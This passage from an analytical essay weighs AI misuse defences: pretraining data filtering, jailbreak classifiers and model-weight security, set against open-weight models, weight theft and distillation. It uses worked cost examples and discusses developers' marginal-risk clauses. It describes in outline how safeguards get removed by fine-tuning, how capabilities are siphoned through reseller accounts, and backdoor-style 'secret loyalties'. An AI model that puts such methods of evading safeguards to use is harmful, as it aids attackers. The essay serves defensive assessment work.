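Even with the factor of 20, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training data. The figures also look inconsistent with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering withstood 300 million tokens. But the two experiments used different subjects, models and tests, and getting better at predicting medical text is probably easier than learning facts for an exam. An assessor therefore can't apply either number to a frontier model. Both experiments do support the ranking, in which protection built in during training lasts longer than protection added afterwards.

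### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data. Much of the knowledge relevant to biological weapons is like this, and a model without it can still write good software or summarise contracts. Developers of specialised biology models have also filtered their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2 leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

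Hacking relies much more on general skill. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find a mistake and test a fix has most of what it needs to exploit the mistake, and developers sell models largely for their ability to program. Defenders also need to know how attacks work. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering training data can limit abilities so closely tied to beneficial ones. Removing enough data to make a model bad at hacking would probably make it a much worse programmer.

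Even for biology, filtering has drawbacks and can fail. In the DETER experiment, every method made the model somewhat worse at both biology and medicine. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers mention filtering but none gives precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result. An assessor should therefore ask what a skilled team could get from the weights after further training, not just whether the developer filtered its data.

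### How this changes the calculation

In the earlier invented example, good safeguards cut the harm added through the product to 0.01 successful attacks a year. An unguarded copy would add 0.27, and novices had a 5% chance of getting one. The expected total was about 0.023, more than half of it from theft.

Suppose filtering reduces what an unguarded copy adds from 0.27 to 0.07. The total is then

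0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.07 = 0.013

Theft now accounts for about a quarter of the total. Losing the classifiers and monitoring does less harm because they have less to protect. Extra weight security also has less benefit, since cutting the chance of a leak from 5% to 1% would have prevented about 0.010 attacks a year before filtering and prevents about 0.002 afterwards. These reductions apply only to the harm the filter covers. A stolen copy would be as useful as ever to a state that wants the model for hacking or AI research.

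Filtering also helps against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak can't extract facts the model never learned. The example leaves this out by keeping the risk through the product at 0.01. Unlike classifiers or weight security, filtering reduces harm through both the product and stolen weights.

This protection is weaker if someone can restore the knowledge and share the result. Suppose a stolen copy has become public, running it costs $5,000 and restoring its knowledge costs $100,000. The 1,000 small groups from the earlier example have $20,000 each, so they can't afford to restore it, but all 50 criminal groups can. If one criminal group publishes its restored version, the small groups can run it for $5,000. This is a realistic worry, since Casper and colleagues count thousands of published text models that people have altered specifically to disable safeguards. For weights that might leak, the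 protection has to hold against the most capable person willing to publish a restored copy.

### Attackers may need neither route

Open-weight models add a third route to the cost model, alongside jailbreaks (J) and theft (T). If O is the cost of getting the same help from a published model, an attacker with budget b gets access if

b ≥ min(J, T, O)

O is very high for anything that published models can't do. Once a published model can do it, O may fall to a few dollars, and neither classifiers nor guarded data centres make any difference.

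The best evidence on how soon this happens concerns hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier hosted ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best hosted models from four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on company networks, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier, though AISI trusts these tests less because there were fewer of them. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

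CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2 was similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Neither result measures the lag for biological weapons, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its tests.

For an attacker, the published model may already be the better choice. SaferAI, the research group behind the comparison of twelve frameworks, gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and it refused none. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. An attacker who can't jailbreak Opus 4.7 can get more help with hacking from a slightly weaker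 model that doesn't refuse. GLM-5.2 is also cheaper. AISI estimated that one of its long simulated attacks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6.

The gap may have narrowed since those tests. In August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). It then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). But AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two hosted models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and cautioned that its results don't predict how quickly open-weight models will match them.

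### What the defences protect is the lead

The example of the hypothetical novices shows how a published model changes the value of the two defences. They succeed 0.11 times a year with the guarded model and 0.30 times with an unguarded copy, and I assume they use whichever available model helps them most.

| Best published model | Successes if the developer's safeguards hold | Successes if novices get an unguarded copy | Attacks the defences prevent |
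|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Gives 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Gives 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

In the middle row, the developer's safeguards work as well as before but prevent about half as many attacks. In the last row they prevent none, and a theft would do no additional harm of this kind. Misuse safeguards and weight security therefore protect only the developer's lead over the best published model. The lead that matters is the one on the dangerous task, with both models' refusals removed. A general ranking of models can be misleading because a published model may be six months behind overall but equally capable at the one task an attacker needs.

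A lead of a few months can still be worth protecting. Suppose the harm that attackers can do with the best model available to them doubles every year. If defences always keep them four months behind the frontier, the harm they can do at any moment is about 21% lower than with no lag. A seven-month lag lowers it by 33%. The benefit lasts as long as the lag does, but the developer has to defend each new model to maintain it.

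The time helps most when defenders can use it to prepare. AISI describes the gap in hacking ability as a preparation period, in which defenders with access to the strongest hosted models can act before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. Microsoft's early fix, for example, protected everyone who installed it before WannaCry. Biological defences take longer. Nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine for every plausible threat in five months, so a short lead in biology mainly postpones the danger.

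### Clauses for relaxing protections

If a published model already helps attackers cause a harm as much as a developer's own model would, it seems wasteful for the developer to keep paying for strong protections against that harm. Several developers have written this idea into their frameworks as marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what attackers can already do.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer created a serious risk for the world by passing, or being about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation. Since version 3, its commitments to delay have depended on what competitors do.

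OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause with stricter conditions. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind can accept lower security when other developers' similar models are no better protected.

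The case for such clauses is that protections have drawbacks. Classifiers block some legitimate biologists, and strict security slows research. If these measures no longer prevent harm, the developer could spend the money on something that does. Overly strict rules may also push people towards less visible tools. Gomes argues that restricting access without supervised alternatives moves activity from services that someone can audit to ones that nobody can. He is writing about countries' access to open-weight models, but the point also applies to a hosted model. A would-be attacker who switches from the product to GLM-5.2 on a private machine no longer risks triggering the product's monitoring.

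The main objection to marginal-risk reasoning is that every developer can point to another developer's model. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models, and any one of them without safeguards would add 0.27 successful attacks a year. If all three companies drop their safeguards, each can truthfully say that its own model adds no risk, because attackers could use either of the others. The three marginal risks add up to zero, but together the companies have added 0.27 attacks a year. No company could reduce the harm by restoring its safeguards alone, so marginal-risk reasoning gives none of them a reason to restore theirs first.

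OpenAI's conditions make this less likely. A developer that must stay more protective than the competitor it cites can't start the decline or fall below that competitor. But it can drop nearly to a careless competitor's level, so the least careful company still influences everyone's standards. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a change would "meaningfully" increase the overall risk, even though it benefits from the change.

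The objection is weaker when the comparison is with a published model, because its weights are already on thousands of computers and no agreement among developers can take them back. A rival with a poorly guarded hosted model can still improve its classifiers or withdraw the model. By then, a developer that had relaxed its own weight security in response might already have had its weights stolen.

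## Choose which defence to strengthen next

An assessor who has estimates for jailbreaks, theft and spread can work out how much each possible improvement would prevent. The invented population from earlier has 1,000 small groups with $20,000 each, 50 criminal groups with $2 million each and 3 state services. A jailbreak costs $100,000, so the criminal groups can afford one and the small groups can't. If there is a 10% chance this year that a state service steals the weights, and a 20% chance that a stolen copy then spreads to everyone, the chance of a public copy is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%. A public copy would give the small groups access too, so the expected number of non-state groups with access is 50 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 70.

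The developer is considering two projects. Better classifiers would raise the cost of a jailbreak to $3 million, more than a criminal group has. Better weight security would cut the chance of theft from 10% to 4%. The table also shows a case where leaks are much more likely. In that case, the chance of theft is 50%, better security would cut it to 20%, and every stolen copy spreads.

| Project | Groups with access if leaks are unlikely | Groups with access if leaks are likely |
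|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 70 | 50 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 550 |
| Better classifiers | 0.02 × 1,050 = 21 | 0.5 × 1,050 = 525 |
| Better weight security | 50 + 0.008 × 1,000 = 58 | 50 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 250 |
| Both | 0.008 × 1,050 = 8.4 | 0.2 × 1,050 = 210 |

If leaks are unlikely, better classifiers keep out 49 groups and better security keeps out 12. If leaks are likely, better classifiers keep out 25 groups and better security keeps out 300, so the developer should choose security.

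The better choice depends on L, the yearly chance that a copy becomes public. Better classifiers keep out the 50 criminal groups unless there is a leak, a gain of 50 × (1 − L). Better security cuts L by 60% in both columns, a gain of 0.6 × L × 1,000. The gains are equal when L is about 7.7%, and below that the classifiers gain more. An assessor who is sure that L is below 5% can therefore recommend the classifiers without knowing whether it is 1% or 4%.

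### What the head count leaves out

The projects may have very different costs. For example, the classifiers might cost $20 million and the security $100 million. When leaks are unlikely, the classifiers would then cost about $0.4 million for each group they keep out, and the security would cost $8.3 million. When leaks are likely, the classifiers would cost $0.8 million per group and the security $0.33 million. In both cases, the project that keeps out more groups also costs less per group, but other prices could change that.

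Head counts also ignore differences in harm. Suppose, as before, that a criminal group is ten times as dangerous as a small group. When leaks are likely, better classifiers keep out 25 criminal groups on average, worth 250 units of danger, while better security keeps out 300 small groups, worth 300 units. Weighting by danger therefore removes most of security's advantage. If criminal groups were more than 12 times as dangerous, better classifiers would be the better choice even when leaks are likely.

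The length of time considered also matters, because a public copy stays public. Suppose leaks are unlikely and the yearly chances stay the same. After five years, the chance that a copy has become public is 9.6% with the old security and 3.9% with the better security. The expected number of groups with access is then about 101 if only the classifiers are improved, and 89 if only security is improved. Improving security becomes the better choice after about four years, provided the old model is still dangerous and nobody has published an equally capable one. For hacking, where open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind, someone will probably publish an equally capable model long before then. If published models are slow to match a biological danger, the benefit of better security has longer to build up.

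The example also uses a single number for weight security, which actually consists of measures against different thieves. Suppose states have a 10% chance of stealing the weights and, if they do, a 20% chance of losing or sharing them. Criminals have a 3% chance of stealing the weights and, if they do, an 80% chance of selling or publishing them. Criminals then account for a 2.4% chance of a public copy, and states for 2%. If the aim is to prevent spread, the next security measure should be one that stops criminals.

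Some criminals succeed with little technical sophistication. In his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish said it was only a slight exaggeration to call Lapsus$ a group of teenagers. Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft, and it took graphics card information and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords from Nvidia. According to Ladish, it broke into Nvidia by deceiving people, without using any secret software flaws. A developer just below SL3 should probably deal with attackers like these before it spends heavily on defending against states, which is harder.

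### Start the slow work early

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on interviews and a workshop with security experts, estimates that an AI company could bring its weight security to SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment. SL5 would take at least five years and need active support from national security agencies. On that estimate, a programme that began in 2026 would reach SL5 in 2031 at the earliest, but the task force drafting the SL5 standard is aiming for 2028 or 2029.

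Some of the delay comes from having to develop new hardware. Gekker and colleagues propose a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the model's computation inside a sealed boundary. They cite leading firms' estimates that tamper resistance against the strongest states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and think the full device is probably several years from production.

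Developers can improve classifiers much faster than weight security, and Anthropic aims to update its classifiers within days to weeks of a new jailbreak. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in 2025, it expected the first version to be imperfect and hoped to "rapidly learn, iterate, and debug it". It was writing about both defences, but this approach suits classifiers better. A developer can replace a classifier that fails, but may learn that weight security has failed only after losing the weights.

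A developer that compares only this year's gains will start security work too late. Suppose better classifiers take three months to build and better security takes three years. Leaks are unlikely today, but the developer expects that in three years its model will be valuable enough to make them likely. This year, better classifiers would reduce the expected number of groups with access by 49, and better security would reduce it by 12. If the developer builds the classifiers and waits for the new model before starting on security, it can expect 525 groups to have access in that model's first year, compared with 210 if the security were ready. It should start the security work now and build the classifiers during the same three years. The two projects mostly need different specialists, so they may compete for money less than the example suggests.

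A developer can start security work early and still put off some of the inconvenience. It can design secure facilities and check its suppliers years before it needs to move its researchers onto an isolated network, which slows their work.

Weight theft can't be reversed, which is another reason to start early. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks from released weights as spreading "internationally and irreversibly". That description concerns deliberate release, but publishing stolen weights has the same result. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, though doing so may also cause harm. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) covered a dispute over a flaw in Anthropic models that the government had flagged as dangerous. Companies were using the same models to find flaws in their own code, so taking the models offline would also have hurt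 defenders.

Irreversibility doesn't always favour security, however, because a developer can fix a jailbreak but can't undo an attack that somebody carried out with its help. Patching helps only if the patch arrives before the harm, which is more likely for a biological weapon that takes months to make than for a quick cyberattack.

### What each defence does that the other cannot

The head count covers people who want a model's help with an attack. Both defences also serve other purposes, and this is the strongest argument against the claim that one is wasted while the other is weak.

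Weight security can stop a rival from catching up by theft. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman considers a developer whose AI greatly accelerates AI research. If others can steal that AI immediately, the developer loses its lead, and any time it spends on safety lets the thief overtake it. A developer with a secure lead can be more careful. Ladish adds that people willing to steal a model are unlikely to be careful. Plans for getting useful work out of an AI that may not be trustworthy depend on cautious developers, and a thief under pressure may race ahead instead.

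Better security also makes it harder to tamper with a model. Stein-Perlman mentions data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and "secret loyalties", in which someone trains a model to secretly serve a particular person or group. Some security measures would also help to contain an AI that misbehaves inside the company. None of this depends on how easily a customer can jailbreak the product. If better security cuts a state's chance of stealing an automated AI researcher from 10% to 4%, that reduction is the same whether a jailbreak costs $10,000 or $3 million.

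But weight security alone can't prevent racing, because rivals can also copy a model's abilities by using the product. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes a joint advisory in which CISA, the NSA and the FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used resellers called "transfer stations" to hide where requests came from, and spread the traffic over pools of premium accounts. The agencies recommend stronger identity checks and closer monitoring of accounts, and suggest that developers could quietly send suspected copiers to a weaker model.

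These are mostly deployment safeguards, so a developer whose main aim is to protect its lead also has reason to pay for them. Z.ai, one of the accused companies, publishes the weights of its GLM models. According to the advisory, Z.ai had used billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop its models' reasoning. If distillation helps models with published weights catch up, it reduces the value of both the original developer's misuse safeguards and its weight security.

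Deployment safeguards also limit everyday misuse, such as fraud and ordinary hacking, by customers who will never try to steal the weights. Even perfect weight security leaves these customers' access unchanged. Timm and colleagues point out that people stopped by one model's safeguards could look for a more helpful model, but that some will give up or settle for worse help.

### The dispute over priority

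Stein-Perlman ranks weight theft and misaligned AI far above misuse through the product. He gives four reasons for thinking product misuse a relatively small problem:

- Misuse as a whole is fairly small compared with some other risks.
- A developer needs only to prevent its model from adding to the help available from open-weight models, poorly guarded models and stolen ones.
- Developers largely know how to prevent misuse.
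- Everyone will notice that misuse is serious before it becomes catastrophic, and companies can then stop offering their models widely.

The claim about knowing how to prevent misuse has held up only partly. FAR.AI's comparison of four developers suggests that the knowledge exists but some companies don't use it. The claim that everyone will notice in time is the weakest. It is plausible for hacking, where small attacks usually come before large ones, but for a biological weapon the first clear warning might be a successful attack.

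His ranking is more persuasive for future models, which he thinks carry almost all the risk. A state would want a model that accelerates AI research far more than one that helps a novice with a known weapon. A developer could accept his ranking for a model that accelerates research and still put classifiers first for its current product.

People who would put safeguards first for biological misuse have a different attacker in mind, a novice who could copy a jailbreak but not steal the weights. Google DeepMind's SL2+ recommendation and Anthropic's exclusion of some insiders rest on similar reasoning. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists seven protections against known chemical and biological weapons. One is weight security, and most of the others, such as real-time classifiers, offline monitoring and rapid response, apply to the product. The list doesn't show how Anthropic divides its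 spending. Putting safeguards first is right if stolen weights rarely spread. In the invented example, it is right whenever the yearly chance of a public copy is below about 8%, but nobody has established the real figure.

People also disagree about who should pay for security against states. In 2024, Ladish guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he said the estimate was not well calibrated. He described a "tragedy of the commons" in which companies that pay for security fall behind those that don't. He still wants individual companies to do everything they can, but he expects too few to follow and wants a public-private partnership. Stein-Perlman's objection to adopting SL5 alone and Anthropic's collective-action argument are based on much the same worry.

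Gekker and colleagues explain why the market doesn't solve this. Each additional layer of protection costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. A company also can't run counterintelligence operations or designate a secure government site. Ladish adds that the testers companies normally hire to attack their systems can't legally do everything a spy service does, such as placing agents among a company's employees. He wants governments to help with testing, but notes that their own defences have a poor record and worries about giving them exclusive control of the technology.

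These are good reasons not to demand SL5 from one company, but much weaker reasons for staying at SL3, since Gekker and colleagues think companies can reach SL4 with private money. Stein-Perlman argues that a company that finds SL5 too expensive to adopt alone should have substantially better security than its rivals and prepare to demonstrate this, say publicly that competition is making security inadequate, and try to coordinate improvements with other developers.

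Companies already pay for some defence against states. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for roles that watch its own staff. It told the US financial regulator that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there, and that it expected more to try. This hiring suggests that the companies see some value in such spending, though it doesn't show that they could stop a state. They therefore have to decide how much further to go.

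*AI Security Priorities* scores security proposals for importance and cost-effectiveness, which could help in choosing which defence to strengthen next. Fourteen experts rated the proposals' importance from 1 to 5, and seven others scored the effort required. The researchers converted the importance ratings to a scale from −10 to 100, on which a 5 counts as 100 and a 4 as only 10. The secure weight module scored 35.5 for importance and 0.03 for cost-effectiveness. Confidential computing, which protects weights and other data while a computer is using them, scored 42.7 and 0.02. An online collection of security resources scored 8.8 for importance but had the highest cost-effectiveness score, 2.29.

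A low score for research on protecting weights doesn't mean that protecting them is poor value for a developer. Gekker and colleagues divide a proposal's importance by effort × (number of existing projects + 1), so it scores badly if many others are already working on it. That penalty makes sense for someone choosing a new research project, but it is irrelevant to a developer deciding whether to protect its own weights, because other people's research on confidential computing doesn't protect them until somebody installs the result. Neither top-ten list includes misuse classifiers, but the agenda is mainly about security, so their absence doesn't show that the experts thought them unimportant. Three of the paper's authors also work for Irregular, which sells some of the testing and auditing services the paper recommends. They disclose this, and independent reviewers checked the paper.

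### Signs of a bad choice

A developer may favour misuse safeguards over weight security because they are easier to measure. Anyone can compare the $58 needed to jailbreak Grok 4.5 with the $14,000 or more needed for Claude Fable 5, and a company that improves its figure gets public credit. Outsiders assessing weight security may have only an anonymous claim that a company is "at or just below" SL3. The argument over *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* ended without agreement partly because the evidence was private. A developer that wants visible progress will therefore be tempted to spend on classifiers even when theft is the larger risk.

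The same mistake can happen within security. Gekker and colleagues warn that companies may optimise for whatever auditors measure without becoming much safer. A company could install 200 of RAND's 262 controls and leave out the difficult ones that matter most. Gekker and colleagues suggest continuous checks that controls are working, and joint exercises in which attackers and defenders share what they learn during the exercise. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. An assessor should ask whether evaluators with that access have tested the less visible defence, and be suspicious if all the recent spending went to the one with a published score.

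The other warning sign is a developer that uses one barrier's weakness to excuse the other's. It might say that guarding the weights is pointless because anyone can jailbreak the product, or that better classifiers are pointless because a state will steal the weights anyway. Each claim can be true on its own. Suppose a jailbreak costs $10,000 and a public leak is certain, so all 1,050 non-state groups have access. Raising the jailbreak cost to $3 million keeps nobody out, because they can all use the leaked copy. Cutting the chance of a leak to 2% also keeps nobody out, because they can all afford the jailbreak. Doing both reduces the expected number of groups with access from 1,050 to 21.

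A developer that considers one project at a time would reject both projects. The assessor should therefore ask the developer for the value of doing both, with a date for each. If the developer says weight security can wait because jailbreaks are easy, it should have a plan to make jailbreaks hard, and weight security must be ready by the time that plan succeeds.
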